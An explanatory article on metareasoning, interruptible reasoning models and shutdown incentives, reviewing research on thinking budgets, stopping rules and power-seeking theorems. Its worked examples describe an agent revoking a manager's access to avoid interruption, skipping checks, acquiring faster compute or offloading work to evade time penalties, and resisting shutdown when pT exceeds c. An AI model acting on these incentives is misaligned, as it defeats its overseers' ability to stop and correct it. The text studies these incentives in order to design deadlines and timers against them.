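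Suppose half the invoices are easy and half are hard, and the agent can't tell which is which at the start. After ten minutes, its answer for an easy invoice has quality 0.9 and won't improve. For a hard invoice the quality is 0.3, and it rises to 0.8 after ten more minutes. Each minute the agent spends subtracts 0.02 from the value of its answer.

| Policy | Expected net value |
|---|---|
| Act after 10 minutes without checking | 0.40 |
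| Act after 20 minutes without checking | 0.45 |
| Check after 10 minutes and continue only if the invoice is hard | 0.55 minus the cost of the check |

The check is worthwhile if it takes less than five minutes of the agent's time, which is equivalent to a loss of 0.10. If it takes longer, the agent should run for the full 20 minutes without checking.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Metareasoning also takes time, so an agent could ask how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend on that question. Thorstad calls this the regress problem in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) studies how to divide limited time between metareasoning and the reasoning it controls, but someone or something still has to calculate that division.

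Russell and Subramanian answer the regress by changing what the designer optimizes. They look for the best program that a given machine can run, where earlier theories looked for the best action or the best sequence of computations. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run.

V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M, averaged over the set of environments **E** in which the designer expects to use it. The program can use a crude rule of thumb to decide how long to think, as long as no other program on the same machine would do better on average.

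Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence* that such a program always exists, because a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs. The number can be enormous. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs.

Russell and Subramanian prove optimality for very simple agents, which run fixed procedures one after another. When time runs out, the agent takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished. In one example, the procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the agent has a known deadline of 10 seconds, the best program runs only the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come at any moment in those 10 seconds, that program has an average quality of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one gives 0.25, and no program does better. Neither program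 does any metareasoning while it runs, because the designer has done it in advance.

The designer then has to deal with the regress. Sanmay Das points out that it isn't obvious which problems the designer should expect the agent to face, and that finding the best program is typically intractable even when the expected problems are clear. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker standard, in which a program is good enough if running it on a machine faster by some constant factor would let it match any other program. To meet this standard for many different time costs and deadlines, they use the doubling schedule for contract algorithms, which again introduces a factor of four.

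### What a price on time does for shutdown

These models of metareasoning don't include an operator who might want to stop the agent, so their implications for shutdown mostly have to be inferred. Hay and colleagues do prove one safety benefit, which is that an optimal agent stops computing with probability one if every computation carries a positive penalty and the possible gain is limited. Without the penalty, an agent might spend another month raising its confidence in a ledger from 99.9% to 99.99%, because it would lose nothing by continuing.

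But finishing here means only that the agent stops thinking and acts. A penalty on thinking, like a thinking budget, leaves the agent free to go on to the next invoice. To give the agent a reason to stop altogether, the designer would have to penalize running time and make sure the remaining work eventually became worth less than the penalty.

A penalty on thinking time also doesn't make the agent accept a stop it disagrees with. This is an inference from the worked example. Suppose the manager interrupts the agent after 5 minutes, when its answer has a net value of 0.29. If the agent continued to its own stopping point at 16 minutes, the net value would be 0.48, so the interruption reduces the net value by 0.18. If the agent could revoke the manager's access in one minute, at a loss of 0.02, doing so would score higher than accepting the interruption.

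A higher penalty per minute of thinking weakens this incentive. At 0.04 a minute, the agent loses only 0.04 from the same interruption, and after 9 minutes it loses nothing. But the penalty must reach 0.10 to remove the incentive at every moment, and at that level the agent doesn't think at all. The manager may also have a good reason to interrupt, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. The penalty gives the agent no information about that reason, and no cause to defer to the manager as the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* defers to its human.

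If a penalty on running time continues after the useful work is done, an agent that can't stop itself would gain from being shut down and might try to get its shutdown button pressed.

A time penalty can also lead an agent to skip checks. In the duplicate-invoice example, searching the payment records has a benefit of 0.4, so the search is worth up to 20 minutes at a penalty of 0.02 a minute, but only 10 at 0.04. This trade-off between time and checking is reasonable if the score of −4 covers all the harm that a duplicate payment does. But if the objective omits that harm and scores a duplicate payment 0, the same as holding the invoice, the expected score is 0.9 with or without the search. Skipping the search then scores higher under any time penalty.

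*Intelligence Under Time Constraints* (Zhang, 2026), a paper on systems that begin computing before they have received the whole question, gives an example of a similar problem. A program guesses the question in advance, with a 60% chance of being right, and later spends a quarter of a second checking the guess. If the guess was wrong, the program starts again and misses its deadline. Zhang's measure counts only correct answers that arrive on time, so the program scores 0.6. Zhang warns that verification can use up the time gained by starting early, but does not add that the program would also score 0.6 without the check. A wrong answer and a late one both count as zero, so the check takes time without raising the score.

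The same reasoning applies to human review. If the clerk takes 30 minutes to answer a question and the agent loses 0.02 a minute while it waits, it loses 0.60 by asking, which is more than the net value of 0.48 in the worked example. A designer who wants the agent to ask questions should therefore suspend the time penalty while it waits.

The last problem is that penalizing computation makes cheaper or faster computing more attractive to the agent. Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed, but an agent with access to a cloud computing account may be able to change the machine it runs on. In a related point about cognition in general, *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that agents can modify some of their own limits, which then become part of what they optimize.

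The worked example shows how large the incentive could be. On a machine twice as fast, quality after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/5). With a time penalty of 0.02 a minute, the agent would stop after 11.5 minutes with quality 0.9 and a net value of 0.67, which is 0.19 more per answer than the 0.48 it gets on the slower machine. Without the penalty, quality would approach 1 on both machines and the agent would gain almost nothing by switching.

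If an agent is penalized only for the minutes it spends thinking, it can run ten copies in parallel to think faster without a larger penalty. Penalizing the total amount of computation prevents this. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a similar training method for language models, which applies a penalty for each token of reasoning. But an agent penalized per token could still reduce its penalty by handing work to another program whose tokens nobody counts, so the penalty has to cover every program the agent can call.

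## Do today's reasoning models keep to a budget and stop well?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. Longer traces usually lead to better answers, so the model resembles an anytime algorithm. But developers mostly train these models on whether the final answer is right, which is weak evidence of how well the model would answer from an unfinished trace.

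Researchers have tested whether reasoning models can give a good answer when someone cuts their reasoning short, and whether they can choose a good stopping point themselves. A model can have the first ability without the second, because software can enforce a thinking budget on a model that would otherwise go on far too long.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested the first ability in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2026). They first let a model solve each problem without interruption. Then they cut its recorded reasoning trace at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue. The problems were 500 grade-school word problems (GSM8K), 500 harder maths problems (MATH-500), the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths contests, and programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The main models were Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2,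 all open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters.

The interruption was a hard stop, a request to speed up or a change to the problem. A hard stop ends the reasoning trace, so the model has to answer immediately. Accuracy generally rose the later the hard stop came, as it would for an anytime algorithm. On AIME problems, early stops reduced accuracy most when the problem needed a trace of intermediate length. They made almost no difference on problems that needed only short traces, and accuracy on those with the longest traces was low even without a stop.

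An early hard stop didn't always end the models' reasoning, however. On AIME and programming problems, the model often continued reasoning inside its answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one program, the model tried in the code comments to work out whether a road was critical to a route, and wrote several times that it was stuck. A stricter stop, which required an immediate answer in a fixed format, shortened the maths answers but made them less accurate. It had little effect on programs, where the model could still reason in the comments.

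Some of the accuracy after an early stop therefore comes from reasoning that the stop was supposed to prevent. A performance profile that counts only the tokens in the trace makes the model look faster than it is. An operator who needs an answer by a fixed time would have to limit the length of the answer too.

### Asking the model to hurry

A request to speed up is gentler because it tells the model that the user wants an answer as soon as possible but lets it continue reasoning. On the easier maths problems, this shortened the output with little loss of accuracy. On AIME and LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell by up to 30%, mainly because the model sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", which they define as stopping after using less than 1% of the space left for reasoning.

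| Point at which the request arrives | GPT-OSS-20B panic rate, AIME | GPT-OSS-20B panic rate, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 30.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 7.1% |
| 70% | 11.1% | 6.0% |
| 90% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

At the 30% point, panic accounted for over 90% of the new errors. In one example, the model had to find the chance that a lottery player won the grand prize, given that she won some prize. Before the request, it had correctly counted 115 winning draws, one of which wins the grand prize, so the correct answer was 1/115. After the request, it ended its reasoning trace and, in its answer, incorrectly calculated 1/210 divided by 115/210 as 1/105.

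Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as GPT-OSS-120B had a panic rate of 52.8%, compared with 30.7% for the 20-billion-parameter version. Training a model to write briefly may not solve it either. When Wu and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning steps very short, its panic rate on AIME at the 30% point rose from 3.8% to 13.1%.

### Correcting the model halfway

An operator may want to correct a model without stopping it. To test how models handle such corrections, Wu and colleagues altered the details of each problem and supplied the right ones partway through. For instance, a problem about paths on an 8 × 8 grid first described the grid as 18 × 18. When the correction came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%.

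Many of the models questioned whether the correction was right and kept using the old details, even though their instructions had told them to expect updates. At the 30% point, this self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after a correction. GPT-OSS showed little of it. Adding a sentence in the model's voice, stating that it had verified the update came from the user, fixed the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only partly on the harder tasks. Outside the laboratory, the same sentence could also lead a model to accept a forged correction.

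These results come from open models because the experiment requires access to the trace while the model is writing it, which commercial providers don't offer. Wu and colleagues approximated the experiment with the commercial model GPT-5.4-Mini by switching off its hidden reasoning and asking it to write its steps in the answer. All three failures appeared, but the model performs far below its normal level in this set-up. The tests also involved no tools, so they don't cover stopping an agent halfway through an action on a website.

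### Training a model for interruptions

Anytime behaviour can also be a training goal. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, introduced a method called AnytimeReasoner, which rewards a model for the answers it can give from unfinished traces. The training maximizes

J = E[ Σⱼ Pⱼ · r(x, z_≤bⱼ) ].

Here x is a question, z is the trace and z_≤bⱼ is the part of the trace that fits in the budget bⱼ. Pⱼ is the probability of drawing that budget, and r is the expected score of the answer the model gives from that part. In the main experiments, the budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The training program cuts each trace at all four budgets, prompts the model for answers at each cut and scores them.

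If the four budgets are equally likely, a trace that supports the right answer from 4,000 tokens onwards earns 0.75, and one that supports it only at 8,000 earns 0.25. Ordinary training would give both a score of 1. Scoring at several budgets also helps to locate the useful reasoning, because an answer that is wrong at 2,000 tokens and right at 4,000 suggests that the reasoning in between made the difference. A separate part of the training teaches the model to draw the best answer from an incomplete trace.

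The main experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 40,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average over budgets up to 8,000 tokens | At 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, trace rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
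| AnytimeReasoner, trace rewarded equally at all four budgets | 46.0% | 52.5% |

Compared with standard training, the method made the model easier to interrupt without reducing its accuracy at full length. But much of the improvement came from parts of the method other than rewarding shorter traces. When only the full-length trace counted towards the reward for thinking, average accuracy was already 1.9 points above standard training. Rewarding the shorter traces added another 1.1 points. In a check on a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage was up to about 5 points.

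The model doesn't need to know its budget in advance, so it works as an interruptible algorithm. It also avoids the repeated restarts of the doubling schedule, because it continues the same trace when given a larger budget.

Qi and colleagues also prove that accuracy at full length is at least as high as the average the training maximizes, provided the model answers at least as well from the whole trace as from part of it. This condition does not always hold. In *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) cut traces at fixed points between 200 and 1,600 tokens and asked seven models to answer from what remained. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 43.9% across the budgets but 32.0% at the largest. On a test of expert-level science questions, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 43.5% but 28.4% at the largest. Keeping the best answer so far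 would prevent this decline, but a model often can't tell which answer is best. The decline may also occur more because models struggle to answer from long unfinished traces than because the reasoning itself does harm, since Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose when traces were cut later.

Zhang and colleagues measure anytime behaviour with an Anytime Index, the area under the curve of quality against budget, scaled from 0 to 100. Each point on the curve is the best score reached at that budget or any smaller one, so the index does not reflect declines like GPT-OSS-120B's.

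They also tried to improve the models without further training by putting pairs of better and worse partial traces of equal length into the prompt. Averaged over maths, science and trip planning, this raised the index for all seven models by 1 to 11 points. The gains were uneven. GPT-OSS-120B's index rose from 45.9 to 78.3 on trip planning but fell from 54.4 to 52.9 on AIME. Neither method trains a model to handle corrections or requests to hurry, which Wu and colleagues suggest as a next step.

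### Dividing one budget among several questions

An agent with a list of tasks has to decide which ones to spend time on. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with maths exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model received all the questions and their point values at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. The test covered five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two DeepSeek-V4 models.

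The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. The correlation between a question's place in the exam and its place in the model's working order was 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order throughout. They also spent fewer tokens on later questions, especially in longer exams. Point values barely correlated with effort (0.00 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest).

As the exams grew from 5 questions to 20, the share of questions that the open models seriously attempted fell from 80% to 40%. The two DeepSeek-V4 models reached only 23% and 29% of the questions on the longest exams. These two models tended to start at the top even when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, and they scored 16 to 19 points lower with that order than when the easy questions came first.

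Some of the effort also went to questions the models had little chance of getting right. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had got wrong when given each one separately with up to 40,960 tokens. Telling the open models to plan their budget raised the share of questions they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but did not make the models favour the valuable questions.

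Fan and colleagues found that on long exams, models did better when the budget was split equally among the questions than when they divided it themselves. In the equal split, each question also had its own prompt. With five questions, models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they divided the budget themselves, but with 20, every model did worse that way, by 5.0 points on average. The separate prompts may also have helped by preventing the questions from interfering with each other. Still, a company with a long list of invoices would probably do better to set a budget for each invoice than to give its agent one large budget for the night.

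### Knowing when to give up

People often abandon a problem when they seem to be making no progress. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) used published data on three kinds of task to compare this habit with the behaviour of six open-weight reasoning models. The largest comparison used 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

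Puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. To separate difficulty from persistence, Wang then compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. The models' ratio of successful to failed length was about half that of people.

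The human records are consistent with selective persistence. People made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter, so some had stopped early and others had worked hard without success. The models' failed traces contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" than successful traces of similar length.

The same pattern appeared in a test of intuitive reasoning. It was weaker in a test of relations between things, where Wang analysed people and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups. Each model made only five to eight errors on that test. Each model attempted each problem only once, so the results compare different models on the same problem and don't show whether a given model's longer attempts are more likely to fail.

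### What a late answer is worth

A good stopping point also depends on when somebody needs the answer. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied this in a simulated laboratory, where a model had to accept or reject a sample using noisy measurements. Accepting a good sample scored 1, accepting a bad one scored −1, and rejecting scored 0, minus a tiny handling penalty. If the answer came late, the system rejected the sample. The main model was Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model that can answer directly or think first.

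In one experiment with 600 decisions, thinking before answering scored 0.123 more per decision than answering directly when the deadline was 60 seconds, and 0.005 more when it was 2.1 seconds.

The number of late answers was only part of the reason, because the late answers were also worth more on average. In a second experiment with 1,200 decisions, 45% of the answers given with thinking allowed arrived within the 2.1-second deadline. These were worth 0.051 on average, while the late ones would have been worth 0.251. The model had produced nearly all the on-time answers without thinking, so the deadline removed most of the cases in which it had decided to think.

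An evaluator could easily miss this by measuring speed and quality separately. The usual estimate multiplies the share of answers on time by the average value of all answers. When every answer is valid, it is too high by

(share on time) × (share late) × (average value of late answers − average value of punctual answers).

Here that is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.200, or about 0.050, which is the difference between the estimate of 0.073 per decision and the true value of 0.023. Comparing only similar decisions reduced the estimate to 0.047, still about twice the true value. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the estimate was again too favourable to thinking, but the repeat did not confirm that answering directly was better at 2.1 seconds.

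The effect may occur only in some models. Barazandeh and colleagues found no clear effect of the deadline on how much thinking helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, which already made good decisions without thinking. They also tested whether stating the real deadline in the prompt helped Haiku or the larger Claude Opus 5.5, and estimated changes of at most 0.02 per decision, though the uncertainty allows for somewhat larger ones.

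A token budget does not guarantee an answer on time either. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The model then generated each answer about half as fast, and the share of answers in thinking mode that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

One remedy is to request a quick answer and a considered one at the same time, and use the considered one if it arrives in time. When replayed on recorded answers, this rule did slightly better than whichever single mode was better at each deadline, by an average of 0.0077 per decision. It cost 1.78 times as much as requesting only the considered answer, and a live test was inconclusive. The combination can be interrupted any time after the quick answer arrives, even if the slower process produces nothing usable until it finishes.

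### Stopping rules that learn

A fixed cap on thinking applies equally to all long traces. In Wang's puzzles, longer traces were more likely to be failures, but in the laboratory decisions, the answers with the most thinking were worth the most. A better rule would depend on what further reasoning is likely to achieve in each case.

Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, built such a rule, called BELT. A small program reads the internal activity of a reasoning model at intervals and estimates four probabilities:

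- that an answer given now would be correct,
- that the answer at the natural end of the trace would be correct,
- that a correct answer will be available at some later point, and
- that the current answer is the same as the final one would be.

A second, simpler program uses these estimates to decide whether to stop, with the goal of maximizing y − λC, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, C is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. This is the value of computation with a fixed penalty on thinking. With λ at 0.00001, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The operator can change λ without retraining the program that makes the estimates.

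On five maths benchmarks, the rule cut token use by 41% for Qwen3-1.7B and 51% for OLMo-3-7B-Think without loss of accuracy. These figures use the settings that worked best on the test problems themselves. With settings chosen on separate problems, one version cut token use by 41% to 44% on Qwen3 and lost at most one point of accuracy.

The comparison with a fixed cap shows how much the choice of stopping point matters. All figures below are for a 50% saving.

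| Model | Full reasoning | Fixed cap | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.7% | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 78.6% | 65.8% | 79.0% |

When it cut reasoning by 40%, the learned rule raised OLMo's accuracy to 81.0%, higher than with full reasoning. Models can overthink, continuing to reason after reaching a correct answer and sometimes replacing it with a wrong one.

Ni and colleagues then applied the rule, trained only on maths, to an OLMo agent in two text-based games. In ScienceWorld, it removed about 85% of the agent's thinking without lowering the score. In ALFWorld, thinking raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, and the rule could cut much less of it.

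A separate program monitors the model and ends the trace, so the model itself has not learned to stop. Both models are small, and the method needs access to their internal activity. An operator could use it with a model that chooses stopping points badly. But the rule only predicts whether an answer will be correct, so it does not protect against a model that is efficiently doing something harmful.

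### Agents that manage their own effort

An agent makes more decisions of this kind on longer projects, such as whether to check a result, repair it, start again or finish. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to a separate controller. In each cycle, the controller assesses what the work has established so far, proposes next steps, weighs them against the remaining budget, and sends instructions to "workers", which are other model calls that do the task. The comparison agent used the same workers but chose each action in a single step, based on its full history.

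Dahal and colleagues tested both agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so these results come from large commercial models. Every call by the controller or a worker counted against the budget. At the largest budgets, the agent with the separate controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain on each benchmark was 3.6 to 4.2 points.

In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The benefit on this benchmark depended on the budget. Scores are the average percentage of hidden tests passed.

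| Model | Agent | 400 calls | 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Single-step control | about 64 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Separate controller | 64.1 | 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Single-step control | 62.7 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Separate controller | 56.6 | 67.2 |

With a small budget, using calls for deliberation can lower the score overall. With a large budget of 1,200 calls, GPT-5.5 under single-step control used only about 18% of them, although results from the agent with a controller indicate that further work could raise the score by nearly eight points. Stopping this early is the opposite of overthinking a single maths problem. Improving an agent's judgment about when to stop can therefore make it run longer, which may surprise an operator who wanted shorter runs.

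Finding a good answer and recognizing it were also separate abilities. On a set of proof problems, Gemini's workers could barely distinguish their correct proofs from their incorrect ones. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect proof, they gave the correct proof the higher confidence rating 55% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The controller rated the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The gap between workers and controller was smaller for the other two models, and better assessment did not always lead the agent to submit the right answer.

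The software enforced the call budget only between cycles, so workers that had already started could finish after the calls had run out, and some runs slightly exceeded the budget. A small excess does little harm in a benchmark, but a deadline would also have to stop workers that are already running.

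## Does a deadline remove the reason to resist shutdown?

Software can cut off a language model's reasoning because the model cannot prevent it. An agent with broad permissions may be able to resist being shut down, so it matters whether it also has a reason to. A deadline may remove that reason, depending on how the incentive to resist grows with the agent's planning horizon.

### Why long horizons favour staying on

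In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best-known result about the incentive to resist shutdown. In their model, the world has a finite number of states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and each state has a fixed reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. They asked how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid that state.

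Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a corridor leading to four rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. If it maximizes its average reward over an endless run, the corridor's reward hardly matters, because the agent passes through only once. It chooses shutdown or one of the four rooms, whichever has the highest reward. Now suppose we assign six different rewards to shutdown, the corridor and the four rooms in every possible way. Shutdown has a higher reward than all four rooms in one-fifth of the arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 80%. With a hundred rooms, it avoids shutdown in 99% of the arrangements.

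Turner and colleagues show that "most" reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. They mean that, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour ending up in another state as favour shutdown.

The tendency to prefer staying on appears only when the agent counts the rooms beyond the corridor. An agent with a discount factor of 0 compares only the next two states, the corridor and shutdown, and each has the higher reward in half of the arrangements. The general theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. A related theorem covers every discount factor, but it requires a close symmetry between the options that follow each action, and few environments have that symmetry.

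The proofs also assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which real agents rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes this assumption. It extends the result to many procedures that a designer can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes.

### From possible rewards to trained agents

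Training excludes many of the reward functions that these theorems count. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study those that remain. They assume that an agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. They call the set of goals that meet this condition the training-compatible goal set. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both compatible with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

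Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down and the others lead only to states it never visited in training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these recurrent states gives another goal that fits the training equally well and favours staying on. With n suitable recurrent states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour staying on, which is 90% if n is nine.

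The swap works only if the agent is patient enough that its visits to the recurrent state, each discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. Suppose the agent first reaches the state at step 100 and can then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.95, the visits add up to 0.12, so the state does not count under the theorem. With 0.97, they add up to 1.6, so it does. By the same reasoning, an agent whose objective ended at step 100 would have only one visit to count, so the swap would no longer guarantee that it prefers to stay on.

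### Objections to the counting argument

The 90% figure is a share of possible goals. It is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set, which Krakovna and Kramar list as a simplifying assumption. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible. A person who finds an unattended albino snake will probably leave it alone, even if they have never seen one, because they have learned not to steal. Listing more things they could do with it, such as scaring children, hardly changes that probability. An agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may likewise honour one in a new situation. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too few such requests, but points out that the theorem does not address this.

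Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a similar objection against Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the rewards it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from how it would act if those rewards were rearranged. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one.

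He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so designers would have an easy way to retire an agent. A natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see the Dreamland states as nearly identical and value them all about as much as shutdown, but this would mean that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

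Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They describe their result as what to expect without prior information, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats it as an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

The objections are strong reasons not to treat the theorems as forecasts, but they weaken the comparison between horizons less. If an agent does optimize a reward that it can collect only while it runs, a longer horizon means it loses more from shutdown. A designer who wants to reduce that loss can calculate how much a deadline would help.

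### What resistance is worth

Suppose an agent earns one point for each minute it works, its run lasts T minutes, and nothing afterwards counts. With probability p, somebody will shut it down near the start. The agent can rule this out by spending c minutes on resistance, for example by revoking the manager's access. Leaving the manager alone loses pT points on average, and resisting loses c points. Resisting therefore pays when

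pT > c.

If the run lasts 10 minutes and resistance takes 2, the agent gains by resisting only if the probability of early shutdown is above 20%. This threshold is c/T, where c is the time resistance takes and T is the length of the run, so doubling the run's length halves the threshold.

| Length of run | Probability of early shutdown above which 2 minutes of resistance pays |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes or less | never |
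| 10 minutes | 20% |
| 1 hour | 3.3% |
| 8 hours | 0.42% |
| 1 week | 0.02% |
| 1 year | 0.0004% |

If the shutdown is equally likely to come at any moment, the agent loses half the run on average, and these thresholds double. In practice, a longer run also gives people more opportunities to intervene. If the risk per minute is constant and small, doubling the length of the run doubles both the chance of an early shutdown and the time the agent could lose, so the risk per minute at which resistance becomes worthwhile falls to about a quarter of its previous value.

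Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, does a similar calculation for an agent that has no deadline but discounts the future. The agent earns 1 per step and faces a probability p of permanent shutdown at each step. It can remove that risk forever by giving up one step's reward and paying a further cost c. This pays when

c < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

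The first term is the value of running without interruption from the next step on, and the second is the value of continuing under the risk of shutdown. With a shutdown risk of 1% per step, the formula gives the following limits.

| Discount factor γ | Highest cost worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none (−0.2) |
| 0.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 48.75 |
| 0.999 | 908 |

Resisting takes a step, so even if c is zero, it isn't worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9. It becomes worthwhile at (1 − √p)/(1 − p), or about 0.91 for this level of risk. The model may overstate the appeal of resistance because it assumes that resistance always succeeds. An agent that expected to be shut down immediately if it failed would need a larger gain to justify trying.

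Saklakov also considers how the operator would respond. If the agent loses nothing by resisting, a rational operator who knows this will shut it down first, so cooperation is unstable. The operator can leave the agent running if it would lose by resisting, so a deadline short enough to make resistance unprofitable would also give the operator less reason to shut it down first.

### Building a shutdown timer

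The calculation with T assumes that nothing after the deadline counts toward the agent's objective. A deadline that exists only in the company's scheduling software doesn't make that true. If the invoice agent's objective extends past six, the agent has a reason to avoid the stop at six, just as it would any other shutdown, and this one is certain to come. The designer has to put the deadline into the reward as well.

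A shutdown timer makes the reward depend on the time, whereas Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that a state gives the same reward whenever the agent visits it. With a timer, the agent gets the ordinary task reward for running until the deadline and a large penalty for running after it.

Let the task last τ steps, with a reward between R_min and R_max at each step and no discounting. The most that the agent's choices can change its total task reward is

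D = τ(R_max − R_min).

At the step after the deadline, the agent receives 0 if it has shut down and −C × D if it is still running, where the designer chooses C > 1. An optimal agent then shuts down in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C, provided some policy is certain to do so.

The proof compares two policies. Let q be the probability that the optimal policy shuts down in time. Even if this policy earns the highest possible task reward, its expected score is at most

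τR_max − (1 − q)CD.

The policy that is certain to shut down never pays the penalty. Even if it does the task as badly as possible, it scores at least τR_min. The optimal policy must do at least as well, so

τR_max − (1 − q)CD ≥ τR_min.

Since τR_max − τR_min equals D, this gives (1 − q)CD ≤ D. The chance of still running, 1 − q, is therefore at most 1/C.

Suppose a run has 600 steps of one second each, with rewards from 0 to 1, and the designer sets C to 100. Then D is 600 and the penalty is 60,000. A plan with a 2% chance of overrunning would lose 1,200 points on average, twice what the whole task could earn. The theorem limits the chance of overrunning to 1%, but an optimal agent will usually be far more careful, because one more second of work earns at most 1 point and so justifies at most a 1 in 60,000 increase in the risk of missing the deadline.

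A learning algorithm can use this reward if it receives the current time as an input. It then estimates the value Q of each action a in each state s separately for each time t:

Q_t(s, a) = R_t(s, a) + E[max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and Q is zero after the final step. The agent scores the remaining steps the same way throughout the run, so it never has a reason to rewrite its objective partway through.

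### Resistance before the deadline

An agent with a timer still has an incentive to resist early shutdown. If someone stops it three minutes into a ten-minute run, it has met the deadline and avoids the penalty, but it loses seven minutes of task reward. The inequality pT > c still applies, where T is now the time left. Resistance that takes two minutes increases expected reward at the start of the run if the probability of early shutdown is above 20%, and after five minutes if it is above 40%. It can't increase expected reward in the last two minutes, because it would use up all the time left.

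The penalty does discourage the agent from blocking the manager when the only way to do so is to damage the mechanism it will later need to shut itself down. A 1% risk of overrunning would lower its expected score by 600 points, as much as the entire task is worth.

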